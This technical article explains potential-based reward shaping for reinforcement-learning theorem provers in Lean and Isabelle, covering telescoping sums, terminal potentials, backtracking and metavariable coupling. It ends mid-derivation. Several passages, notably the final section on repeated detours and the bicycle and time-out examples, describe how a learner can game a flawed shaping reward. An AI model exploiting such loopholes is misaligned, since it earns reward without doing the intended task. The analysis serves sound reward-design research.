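# Backtracking in proof search and the state assumptions of potential-based reward shaping

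## What are proof search and potential-based shaping?

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs that check each inference in a proof written in a formal language. A prover is software that searches for such proofs without a person choosing the steps. In many recent provers, a machine-learned model proposes the next step, and developers train that model by reinforcement learning, letting it try and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The obvious thing to reward is a finished proof, but finished proofs are rare, especially early in training, so developers look for smaller rewards that mark progress. Potential-based reward shaping is the best-known way to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

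Proof search is an awkward case for potential-based shaping. Suppose the training system rewards a prover for reaching a statement that looks almost proved. That line of attack then fails, so the prover goes back to an earlier statement and tries something else, which also looks like progress and earns another reward. It is unclear whether these rewards are still harmless, because the mathematics behind shaping assumes one connected sequence of situations, and a search that jumps back to earlier statements does not obviously produce one.

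### A three-tactic proof and the search behind it

Here is a complete Lean proof that if a proposition p holds, then at least one of q and p holds:

```lean
theorem weaken (p q : Prop) : p → q ∨ p := by
  intro h
  right
  exact h
```

The statement after the colon is the first *goal*. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with its local hypotheses. Each line after `by` is a *tactic*, a command that turns a goal into zero or more new goals. The tactic `intro h` moves p into the hypotheses under the name h and leaves the goal q ∨ p. Next, `right` commits the proof to the right-hand side, which leaves the goal p. Finally, `exact h` supplies h as the proof of p and closes the goal, meaning that no new goals are left in its place. Some tactics leave several goals. For example, `constructor` turns the goal p ∧ q into one goal for p and another for q. The *proof state* consists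 of all the goals open in the proof assistant at one moment and whatever links them. This example never has more than one open goal, so the goal and the proof state are nearly the same.

Lean uses the three tactics to build a single expression, `fun h => Or.inr h`, and passes it to the *kernel*, the small program that checks finished proofs. Isabelle also relies on a small kernel. This makes the final reward unusually trustworthy for reinforcement learning, because however odd the model's suggestions are, the theorem counts as proved only if the kernel accepts the result. The training system must also reject placeholders such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.

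The printed proof hides the search. At the second line a prover has no way of being sure that `right` is the correct choice, and it may well try `left` first:

| Step | Starts at | Tactic | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G0: p → q ∨ p | `intro h` | G1: q ∨ p, with h : p |
| 2 | G1 | `left` | G2: q, with h : p |
| 3 | G1 | `right` | G3: p, with h : p |
| 4 | G3 | `exact h` | closed |

G2 is a dead end, because q is an arbitrary proposition and the only hypothesis concerns p. So the prover *backtracks*, meaning it leaves the current branch and resumes work at a goal it reached earlier. This move, here from G2 back to G1, is called a *jump*, and no tactic runs during it. The *search tree* records all goals reached and tactics tried on one theorem, including dead ends. The *proof tree* is the part of the search tree that makes up the finished proof, here everything except G2. The expression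 that the kernel checks contains nothing from `left`.

In such a search, a learned model called the *tactic policy* proposes tactics for a goal, and a fixed or learned rule called the *search controller* selects which goal in the search tree the prover works on next. In the table, the tactic policy proposes `left` and `right`, and the search controller returns the prover to G1.

### Decision processes and rare rewards

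Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a standard definition. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution τ(s, a) over next states, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each transition, and a discount factor γ. The word "Markov" refers to the form of τ: the chances of the next state depend on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. A *trajectory* is a chain of transitions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \ldots$, and its *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along it:

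$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A discount factor below 1 makes late rewards worth less than early ones.

Proving can be modeled in this form in more than one way. In the *goal-level process*, the states are single goals or proof states and the actions are tactics. In the *search-level process*, each state is a whole search tree together with the budget spent so far, and choosing where to resume the search is an action.

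If the goal-level process gives a reward of 1 for the transition that completes the proof and 0 for all others, the three-tactic proof above has a return of 0.9² = 0.81 at γ = 0.9. Every failed attempt has a return of 0, even one that stopped a single tactic short. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, note that under such sparse rewards all unsuccessful trajectories have the same sum of rewards, so nothing guides the learner before its first success, and after that success it still has to work out which steps deserve the credit. The chance of finding a proof at random also falls quickly with the proof's length. If each goal offers ten plausible tactics and only one sequence works, random choice finds a three-tactic proof on average once in a thousand attempts and a ten-tactic proof once in ten billion.

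### Why the extra reward needs a particular form

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) is the field's standard cautionary example. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance and then to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward whenever it headed towards the goal and kept that reward when it turned back.

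Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, the last move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, one step forward and one step back give a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. Every extra round trip raises the total, so the agent maximizes its reward by never finishing. If the designer instead assigns the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and makes the bonus equal to the change in value, the step back has a bonus of −3 and the round trip totals −2, the same as without any bonus.

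That repair is potential-based shaping. A *potential* Φ assigns a number to each state, usually an estimate of how close the state is to success; in a prover, to a finished proof. The *shaping reward* for a transition from s to s′ is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent trains on R + F, while R alone still decides how good its behaviour is.

What the shaping reward adds to the return follows from a short calculation. Take a trajectory with states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and sum the discounted shaping rewards:

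$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})
&= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) \\
&= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\Phi(s_t) \\
&= \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\Phi(s_{t}) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\Phi(s_t) \\
&= \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line inserts the definition, and the second splits the sum in two. The third renumbers the first sum so that each state's potential carries that state's index. The potential of every state from $s_1$ to $s_{T-1}$ now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same power of γ, so the two terms cancel. This cancelling is called *telescoping*, and it leaves only the terms for $s_0$ and $s_T$.

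The Lean proof can serve as a check. Let γ = 0.9, let the potentials of G0, G1 and G3 be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and let the closed state have potential 0. The shaping rewards along the finished proof are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 for `intro h`, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 for `right`, and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for `exact h`. After discounting, the negative reward at the last step outweighs the two earlier positive ones, and the sum is 0.25 + 0.198 − 0.648 = −0.2, which is −Φ(G0).

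If a trajectory never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices do not affect s₀, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. Circling stops being attractive because it cannot raise the agent's total shaping reward. However, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, that a cycle can still contain steps with positive shaping rewards.

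### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a two-part theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The first part is sufficiency, meaning that the shaped and original processes have the same optimal policies for any potential Φ, however poor an estimate it is. This property is usually called *policy invariance*.

The second half is necessity. Without further assumptions about the process, any reward transformation outside the potential form may produce suboptimal policies, apart from multiplying the task reward by a positive constant. Readers often drop the qualification about further assumptions, but it means that the claim concerns which transformations are safe in every MDP. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) likewise describes the potential form as an addition that keeps the set of optimal policies "under arbitrary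 transition dynamics".

Cycles explain why shaping rewards must be potential-based to guarantee unchanged optimal policies, at least without discounting. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start by requiring the shaping rewards around any cycle to sum to zero. If they do, the shaping rewards between two states have the same sum along every route, so one can fix a base state, define Φ(s) as the sum along any route from there to s, and recover F as a difference of potentials. If some cycle has a positive sum, there is an MDP, with that cycle in it and little else to gain, in which the shaped agent repeats the cycle forever. If the sum is negative, there is an MDP in which the shaped agent avoids the cycle even though the task reward makes it slightly worthwhile.

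For sufficiency there is a proof that does not sum over trajectories at all, and Klassen's slides give it in full. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Bigr].$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

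$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped process, and Q\* − Φ solves it. The solution is unique when γ is below 1, so the shaped values are Q′ = Q\* − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. As Klassen remarks, the same identity holds for the values of any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

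The choice of potential doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can change how long the learner takes to find one. The ideal choice is Φ = V\*, the optimal value of each state. Every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero on average and every other action earns less, so the learner can tell good actions from bad after a single step. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time from potentials based on distance and on subgoals. In one of their tasks, which Klassen's slides describe, an agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. The state therefore had to record the flags already collected as well as the agent's position. Similarly, if a potential is to credit a prover for subgoals it has already closed, the state must record them.

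### When the episode ends

Training runs in episodes, and an episode stops. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then has no chance to shrink to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much harm it can do with a state from which two actions lead to two different terminal states. The first pays nothing and has potential 1000. The second pays 100 and has potential 10. The state before them has potential 0, so the shaped rewards are:

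- first terminal state: 0 + 1000γ, which is 900 at γ = 0.9;
- second terminal state: 100 + 10γ, which is 109 at γ = 0.9.

Here, shaping reverses the correct choice for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the trajectory ends. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it and continue.

He had earlier suggested a different fix, giving no shaping reward on the last transition. This fails because dropping the last term from the telescoping sum leaves $\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1}) - \Phi(s_0)$, so the same problem arises with $s_{T-1}$ instead of $s_T$.

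Provers usually work under a limit on steps or time, and a time-out ends an episode just as a finished proof does. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state that the zero condition also covers episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps. For example, suppose γ = 1 and a finished proof earns 1. Policy A finishes the proof half the time and otherwise times out at a hopeless goal with potential 0. Policy B never finishes a proof and always times out at a promising goal with potential 0.8. If the time-out state keeps its potential, A averages 0.5 and B gets 0.8 (both less the same Φ(s₀)), so training favours B even though it proves nothing. If the final potential is set to zero, B gets 0 and training favours A.

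Without discounting, the final potential can be any fixed number. In Klassen's row of positions, the goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because the goal is the only place to end and every policy that reaches it receives the same 9. With discounting, a fixed final potential $c$ contributes $\gamma^T c$, which the agent can change by ending sooner or later unless $c$ is zero.

The condition is needed because the process is cut short at the terminal state, not because the 1999 theorem needs correcting. If the process stayed in that state forever and kept receiving the shaping reward, each further step would add (γ − 1)Φ(s_T). The discounted sum of these rewards is exactly $-\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which cancels the leftover term. An implementation that stops at the terminal state omits these rewards, so it has to set the potential there to zero instead.

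### Four conditions for the telescoping sum

People often say that shaping "assumes Markov states". The phrase runs together two requirements that matter very differently for a prover. The telescoping sum is a fact about a single trajectory. It contains no probabilities, and the derivation used only the following:

1. **Each step starts where the last one ended.** In the definition of Skalse and colleagues a trajectory is a chain of concatenated transitions, so the theory never has to state this separately. The search in the table violates it: `left` ends at G2 and `right` starts at G1. Unless the jump counts as a step of its own, the four tactic steps do not form a trajectory.

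2. **A state has the same potential on arrival and on departure.** Otherwise the plus and minus terms for that state do not cancel. A potential may change over the course of training, provided the system values each state once per visit and uses that number in both places. Bahrpeyma gives an example of how this goes wrong in practice: a system stores old transitions, then recomputes the arrival potential with a newer model and leaves the departure potential as it was.

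3. **The discount in the shaping reward matches the clock that discounts the return.** If a step advances the clock by k ticks, the shaping reward has to be $\gamma^k\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

4. **The agent cannot influence the final term.** In practice this means a terminal potential of zero, at time-outs as well as at finished proofs.

The third condition is easy to break by accident, since "progress" suggests the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose a designer adds that difference to the reward while the return has γ = 0.9. The start has potential 0, and the first step leads to a state with potential 10. The agent can then wait or finish. Finishing gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode at potential 0. Finishing at once gives a return of 10 + 0.9 × (5 − 10) = 5.5, while waiting ten steps first gives 10 + 0.9¹¹ × (5 − 10), or about 8.4. Without shaping, the two returns are 4.5 and about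 1.6. The plain difference therefore favors waiting, because the agent receives the 10 immediately and waiting discounts the later net loss of 5 more heavily. In a prover, the corresponding question is whether a failed tactic call or a jump uses up a tick.

When the four conditions hold, policy invariance in one useful sense follows immediately, and the Markov property plays no part in it. Take the case of a zero terminal potential. On every trajectory the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). Averaging over the trajectories that a policy π produces gives

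$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)],$$

where J is the expected return from the start. The last term is the same for all policies. So shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies by expected return, including policies that remember the past, and it does so even if the next state depends on things that the state description leaves out.

### What the Markov property adds

The identity Q′ = Q − Φ(s) needs the Markov property because it assumes that Q(s, a) is a single number. The goal alone may not determine that number. For example, a prover might reach a goal half the time with three steps of its budget left and half the time with one. A quick, time-limited automatic tactic closes the goal on 30% of calls and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A slower route takes three tactics and always works, so it is worth 1 with three steps left and 0 with one. If the state is only the goal, the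 slow route has no single value there. A learner that tries to estimate one gets an average that depends on how often its earlier choices brought it to the goal with three steps left.

The same example shows why there may be no optimal policy without memory. A policy that looks only at the goal and always takes the slow route succeeds 50% of the time. One that always uses the quick tactic succeeds about 48% of the time, averaging 65.7% (1 − 0.7³) when three steps remain and 30% when one remains. Choosing between them at random does no better than 50%. A policy that also tracks the budget can take the slow route when enough steps remain and use the quick tactic otherwise, which succeeds 65% of the time. Shaping under the four conditions preserves the ranking of these policies, but it cannot supply the missing budget information. Adding the remaining budget to the state would supply it. By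 the same logic, a potential may depend on the whole history if the history counts as part of the state.

The necessity result also depends on the Markov setting, since it quantifies over MDPs. For any shaping reward outside the potential form, there are transitions and task rewards for which it misleads the agent. A designer who knows the process may be able to rule those out. As Bahrpeyma reads the theorem, no other form is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics, and wider classes of harmless rewards exist under stronger assumptions. In Lean, each tactic has a fixed effect on each goal. A progress bonus that breaks the potential form might therefore be harmless in a given prover, but someone has to show this for that prover, because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

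## Where do Lean and Isabelle provers backtrack, and what is the state when they do?

The search for `weaken` broke the chain of steps once, when it jumped from G2 back to G1. How often a real prover breaks the chain depends on which part of the system backtracks. A tactic can backtrack internally, the search controller can jump between goals, and the model can issue an undo command or rewrite a proof that the proof assistant rejected.

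### Inside a tactic

Lean's `first` runs a list of alternatives in order until one succeeds. When an alternative fails, Lean restores the tactic state that it saved beforehand and runs the next one. The related command `try` does the same with "do nothing" as its last alternative. With `first`, everything after `intro h` in the earlier proof becomes a single step:

```lean
theorem weaken (p q : Prop) : p → q ∨ p := by
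  intro h
  first
    | (left; exact h)
    | (right; exact h)
```

Lean runs `left` on G1 and gets G2. When `exact h` fails on G2, Lean restores G1 and succeeds with `right`. Seen from outside, the sequence of states goes directly from G1 to a closed goal. G2 is not in the sequence, so it needs no potential and the sequence stays connected.

Once one alternative succeeds, `first` does not try the others, even if a later tactic fails. If the proof contained `first | left | right` and then `exact h` on the next line, `left` would succeed, `first` would not try `right`, and `exact h` would fail, so the prover would have to backtrack itself.

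Isabelle can keep alternatives open for longer. The Isabelle implementation manual defines a tactic as a function from a goal state to a lazy sequence of possible successor states, with later states computed only on demand. An empty sequence means failure. When a proof chains two tactics with the combinator `THEN`, Isabelle applies the second tactic to every successor from the first, so a dead end under one successor leaves the others available. For example, if the goal is q ∨ p and p is a hypothesis, the `rule` part of the method `(rule disjI1 disjI2, assumption)` offers both sides of the disjunction. `assumption` then fails on q and succeeds on p, and the whole method counts as one step.

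The same manual documents ready-made searches that run inside a tactic. Isabelle's `BEST_FIRST` keeps a list of states ordered by their estimated distance from a solution, usually the size of the state. This estimate resembles a potential, but the search uses it only to order states, not to reward a learner.

The command `back` makes this hidden backtracking visible. After `apply (rule disjI1 disjI2)` alone, Isabelle shows the first successor, whose goal is q, and `back` replaces it with the next, whose goal is p. Isabelle's *more explicit markup and explanation of the improper status of 'back'* (2014), a change to the system's documentation and source code, recommends the command for exploration and advises against it in finished proofs. If a prover is allowed to issue `back`, the state has to include the rest of the result sequence, because the command's effect depends on it and the printed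 goal doesn't show it.

A single tactic call can contain an entire proof search. *Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023) presents a Lean tactic that builds a search tree from rules the user chooses. Of 173 lemmas about lists, the tactic proved 109 outright with one call each, and 163 once a person had supplied the inductions. Lean took about 2.5 times as long to check the Aesop version of the file as the version with hand-written proofs. The extra time matters if γ applies per second rather than per tactic call, because an Aesop call can then span many more time steps than `intro`.

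### In the search controller

Aesop's internal loop is also a best-first search. The user gives each rule a success probability. The starting goal has priority 100%, and each new goal's priority is its parent's priority multiplied by the probability of the rule that produced it. Aesop expands the goal with the highest priority, using the most promising rule it has not yet tried there. The goal then goes back into the queue so that Aesop can try other rules on it, unless the user has marked the rule it used as safe.

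Inside Aesop, this order of work is invisible from outside. A learned prover with a best-first controller can run much the same loop in the open, with probabilities from the tactic policy in place of the user's. Suppose the starting goal R has two applicable tactics, with probabilities of 75% and 50%, and every later goal has one, with a probability of 50%. Applying Aesop's rule by hand gives this run:

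| Expansion | Starts at | Probability of tactic | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R (100%) | 75% | A (75%) |
| 2 | R (100%) | 50% | B (50%) |
| 3 | A (75%) | 50% | A1 (37.5%) |
| 4 | B (50%) | 50% | B1 (25%) |
| 5 | A1 (37.5%) | 50% | A2 (18.75%) |

No expansion starts from the state where the previous one ended. The rows describe a tree, so reading them in order does not give the trajectory that the telescoping sum requires. Some provers also request several tactics per expansion, in which case an expansion has no single end state.

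Monte Carlo tree search jumps for a different reason. On each iteration it chooses a place to work by weighing the estimated value of a state against how little the search has explored it. A recent version appears in Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, a Lean prover that uses general language models without training them. Starting at the root, the search scores the option of expanding the current state s as

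$$V(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_s+1)}{1+e_s}}$$

and the option of moving down to a child s′ as

$$V(s') + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_s+1)}{1+n_{s'}}}.$$

Here V is the estimated value, n counts visits, $e_s$ counts the expansions already made at s, and c sets the weight on exploration. In an example with c = 1, the root has value 0.5, and the search has visited it three times and expanded it twice. Its only child has value 0.4 and one visit. Expanding the root scores 1.18 and moving to the child scores 1.23, so the search moves to the child. On the next iteration, the root has four visits and the child has two. Expanding the root now scores 1.23 and moving to the child scores 1.13, so the search expands the root again. The goals and their estimated values have not changed between iterations. The choice depends on counts stored in the tree, so in a process whose states are single goals, the state does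 not determine where the search will work next.

Such returns contribute a good share of the proofs found by search. VERITAS first samples five complete proofs per theorem and searches only if all five fail. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the search added 37 proofs with the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 and 53 with GPT-6 Luna. Of these, 12 of the 37 and 16 of the 53 came after the first expansion.

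### In the model's own actions

Acharya and colleagues built a baseline agent, in the style of the earlier system COPRA, in which the model proposes one tactic at a time and can itself take a tactic back. Each query gives the model the current goal and the tactics that have already failed there. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent proved 85.7% of the miniF2F test theorems, compared with 86.9% for VERITAS. The difference is within the noise, but the agent's search cost about three times as much.

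If the undo command counts as an action, the log contains a step from G2 to G1 and the chain stays connected, but the state must then determine where "undo" leads. A prover can reach the same open goals by two routes, and undoing the last tactic returns it to different earlier goals on each. The state must therefore include the path as well as the open goals.

Other provers write a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and write another. One miniF2F theorem states that a number above 10 that is both a square and a cube must be at least 64. All five of Claude Haiku's first attempts failed at the same line. VERITAS kept the tactics Lean had accepted before that line, stored the goal Lean reported there as a new state, and finished the proof from it by a different argument. The sequence of proof states in this run jumps from the point of failure to the stored goal, but the sequence of texts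 the model reads can remain connected if each new text contains the previous one and Lean's report on it.

In VERITAS, a state includes the theorem, the accepted tactics, the current goal and the rejected attempts. When the search returns to a goal after a failure, the state is therefore slightly different, because the list of rejected attempts is longer. A potential that depends on this list may reasonably fall, since a goal seems harder after twelve failed attempts than before any.

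Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested two branching systems on Lean tasks that require verified programs. One branches on partial proofs, and the other on the complete working contexts of subordinate agents, including what those agents have read and tried. The context-based system solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks at a lower cost than a single agent working without branching, but the single agent did better on the hardest tasks, which Yao attributes to uninterrupted iteration. This is indirect evidence that a model's chance of success depends on what is in its context as well as on the proof state, and a potential computed only from the proof state cannot reflect that.

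### How a prover gets back to an earlier state

Text editors communicate with Lean through a protocol that tracks a cursor in a file, which suits people better than search programs. *Pantograph* (2024) introduces an interface built for search. It lets a program apply a tactic to a chosen goal, receive the resulting state and continue from there. The program refers to stored states by number, so it can apply `left` to state 1 and later apply `right` to the same state. LeanDojo, an older Python interface, can also save and resume proof states.

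Two other common interfaces work the same way. The Lean REPL, a program that accepts commands and returns Lean's responses, numbers each proof state and takes each tactic with the number of the state to apply it to. PISA, an interface to Isabelle for learned provers, stores states under names that the search program chooses, and each new step names the state it starts from. Neither Lean nor Isabelle overwrites the old state when a tactic runs, so going back uses some memory but doesn't require redoing any proof steps.

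Because of this convenience, the training log for `weaken` would contain the four tactic calls but no entry for the jump. The jump can be inferred only because `right` is called on state 1 just after `left` produced state 2. Training code that computes one shaping reward per logged call therefore assigns no reward to the jump unless a programmer adds one.

### When one goal changes another

So far the examples have treated each goal as if it stood alone. This fails when two goals share an unknown. To prove that some natural number x satisfies 2x + 5 ≤ 10, a prover can postpone the choice of x. Lean then creates two goals:

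- ?x : ℕ, which asks for a natural number;
- 2?x + 5 ≤ 10, which asks for a proof about that number.

The symbol ?x is a *metavariable*, a placeholder for an expression that the proof has not yet fixed. Goals in Lean are also metavariables, since each stands for a missing piece of the final expression, so the proof state in *Pantograph* consists of all metavariables, including those that already have values. Lean researchers call it *metavariable coupling* when goals share a metavariable. Here, the prover can change the inequality without applying a tactic to it. If it closes the goal ?x with 2, the inequality becomes 9 ≤ 10, but if it uses 7, the inequality becomes 19 ≤ 10, which is false.

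Proving one goal can also close another. Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues (2026) give the example ?x ≥ 2 in *Nazrin*, a paper on a learned prover for Lean. Proving it by reflexivity (every number is at least itself) forces ?x to be 2, which also closes the goal ?x : ℕ. They also describe a case with three goals: a natural number ?x, a proof that ?x is odd and a proof that ?x is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors). Any natural number closes the first goal. A potential that counts open goals would register this as progress, although almost every choice makes the other two goals impossible to prove together.

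Coupling can do real damage to shaping when each goal has its own potential. Suppose that γ = 1, that a finished proof earns 1, and that the potential of a goal is the true chance that the prover will go on to close it. The training system has already credited the prover with 0.6 for reaching 2?x + 5 ≤ 10. The prover now picks a number for ?x. With 2, the inequality has a potential of 0.95, allowing for a 5% chance that the time runs out. With 7, its potential is 0. When work on the inequality resumes, the shaping rewards subtract its present potential, and the episode ends at potential 0. Leaving out the charge for closing ?x, which is the same for both choices, the totals are:

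| Choice of ?x | Credit on arrival | Charge on departure | Expected task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The two choices have the same shaped return, even though one almost guarantees a proof and the other rules it out. With an accurate potential Φ′ after the choice, the total is always 0.6 − Φ′ + Φ′ = 0.6. The more accurate the estimate of each goal's prospects, the more completely the shaping reward cancels the effect of the choice.

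The problem disappears if the potential is defined on the full proof state. With both goals open, the state has potential 0.6. Choosing 2 raises the potential to 0.95, for a shaping reward of 0.35, while choosing 7 lowers it to 0, for a shaping reward of −0.6. The later deductions then cancel correctly, and the totals are 0.95 and 0, respectively.

Limperg and From found another way around coupling, though they were concerned with search rather than reward. Suppose a tactic reduces x ≤ z to x ≤ ?y and ?y ≤ z. Reflexivity closes x ≤ ?y by setting ?y to x, while a hypothesis x ≤ a would close it by setting ?y to a. A depth-first search can commit to one assignment and erase it when it backtracks, but a best-first search has to keep both. Their prover, Aesop, leaves the original goal ?y ≤ z unchanged and adds a copy under each choice, x ≤ z under the first and a ≤ z under the second. Each node's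 statement therefore stays the same throughout the search, and so does a potential based on that statement. However, Aesop repeats work because it treats the copies as unrelated goals and applies its rules to each from scratch.

### Goals that look the same

A language model usually receives a goal as text, which can omit information the proof depends on. Aniva and colleagues give the example of proving that some natural number x satisfies x − 2 = 0. Postponing the choice of x leaves the goal ?x − 2 = 0, with the type of ?x listed as a separate goal. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0, 1 and 2 all satisfy the equation, whereas over the integers only 2 does. The line `⊢ ?x - 2 = 0` is identical in both cases, so a model that receives only that line lacks the information needed to determine which values work.

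The current state can also omit open goals. *Pantograph* has an automatic mode that keeps all open goals in the current state. If the search program switches it off, working on one goal leaves its siblings *dormant*, meaning unproved but absent from the current state. For example, a proof of 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity creates the goals 2 ≤ ?z, ?z ≤ 5 and ?z : ℕ. After `exact 3` closes the goal ?z, the current state contains no goals. The command `goal.continue` brings back 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5. Training code that ends an episode when the list of goals is empty would stop with both inequalities unproved.

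If two branches reach the same goal, one proof can serve both, so a prover may merge the two nodes. The search tree then becomes a graph, in which a node can have several parents. The graph can also contain loops, since applying symmetry to a = b gives b = a, and applying it again gives a = b. To merge nodes safely, the prover needs an equality test that doesn't rely on the printed text alone. Isabelle's `Thm.eq_thm` compares conclusions and hypotheses and ignores the names of bound variables, which don't affect meaning. Coupled goals need more care, because two goals that both read ?x − 2 = 0 may refer to different unknowns with different sibling goals.

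Merging does not affect a potential that depends only on the merged goal, because the goal has the same value whichever way the search reached it. A potential that depends on the route can cause errors. Suppose that Φ falls by 10% with every tactic, and that the prover stores one value per node. It first reaches a goal after three tactics and stores 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, then reaches the same goal again after five. If the system adds 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 on arrival and subtracts the stored 0.73 on departure, the total reward is 0.14 too low. The prover can avoid this by leaving the route out of the potential or by keeping the nodes separate.

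### Which state can meet the four conditions

No definition of the state guarantees that the discount matches the clock, which depends on how the reward code counts failed tactics, long tactic calls and jumps. The other three conditions for the telescoping sum do depend on the choice of state:

| State | Steps connect | Same potential on arrival and departure | Final potential outside the agent's control |
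|---|---|---|---|
| Printed goal | Only on a single branch, or if jumps count as steps | Not when work elsewhere changes the goal | Needs a separate signal that the episode is over |
| Full proof state | If jumps count as steps | Yes, if the potential reads only the proof state | Finished proofs are visible; time-outs need a separate signal |
| Search tree with budget spent | Yes | Yes, if the potential reads only the tree and budget | Yes, if the potential is zero at every finished proof and time-out |

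When goals are identified by their printed text, coupling is a problem even if every jump is in the log. The prover leaves a goal printed as 2?x + 5 ≤ 10 and, with ?x now set to 2, resumes at 9 ≤ 10. Treating the text as the state breaks the chain of states, while treating both texts as one goal gives that goal two potentials.

If the state is the whole search tree, switching from one goal to another does not change the state. In the best-first run above, the tree starts with one goal and gains one at each expansion. The second expansion produces B and the third works on A, but the third still starts from the tree that the second left.

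The full proof state is smaller and closer to what existing provers store, but the training code must insert the missing jumps. For `weaken`, it must add a fifth transition, from G2 to G1, with a shaping reward of γΦ(G1) − Φ(G2).

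## How can backtracking make a prover earn the same progress twice?

If the training code gives no reward for jumps, a failed detour can raise a prover's total reward. The search for `weaken` after `intro h` has run shows this. Let the root be the goal q ∨ p, let x be the dead end q that `left` produces, and let y be the useful goal p that `right` produces. Set γ = 1 and give a checked proof a reward of 1. The potentials, new for this example, are 0.2 for the root, 0.6 for x, 0.5 for y and 0 for the finished proof. The value for x is much too high, but learned models make such mistakes, and potential-based shaping is supposed to be harmless however poor the potential is.

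The direct proof earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for `right` and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for `exact h`. The total is 0.8, which is the task reward minus the root's potential. Now suppose the prover tries `left` first, and the code computes one shaping reward per tactic call, from the goal where the tactic ran to the goal it produced:

| Step | Reward if jumps earn nothing | Reward if jumps count |
|---|---|---|
| `left`: root → x | +0.4 | +0.4 |
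| jump: x → root | none | −0.4 |
| `right`: root → y | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| `exact h`: y → closed | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If the reward omits the jump, each detour adds 0.4, and n detours bring the total to 0.8 + 0.4n. If nothing limits n, there is no best policy, because one more detour always increases the total. The bicycle agent rode in circles for the same reason, since it was rewarded for moving toward the goal but not penalized for moving away.

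A prover that can't run `left` twice on the same goal can still earn the same progress again, because in Lean `apply Or.inl` and `refine Or.inl ?_` lead to the same dead end. Merging equal goals would catch these repeats, but the prover could first run `have h1 : True := trivial`, which adds a useless hypothesis and so makes the goal formally new. A harder theorem also has many different dead ends that look promising, and n counts all of them.

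### The surplus from unpaid jumps

The general formula takes only a few lines. Assume for now that each tactic leaves at most one goal. Let tactic i start at goal $u_i$ and end at goal $v_i$, for i from 1 to m. Adding up the rewards for the tactic calls and regrouping the terms gives

$$
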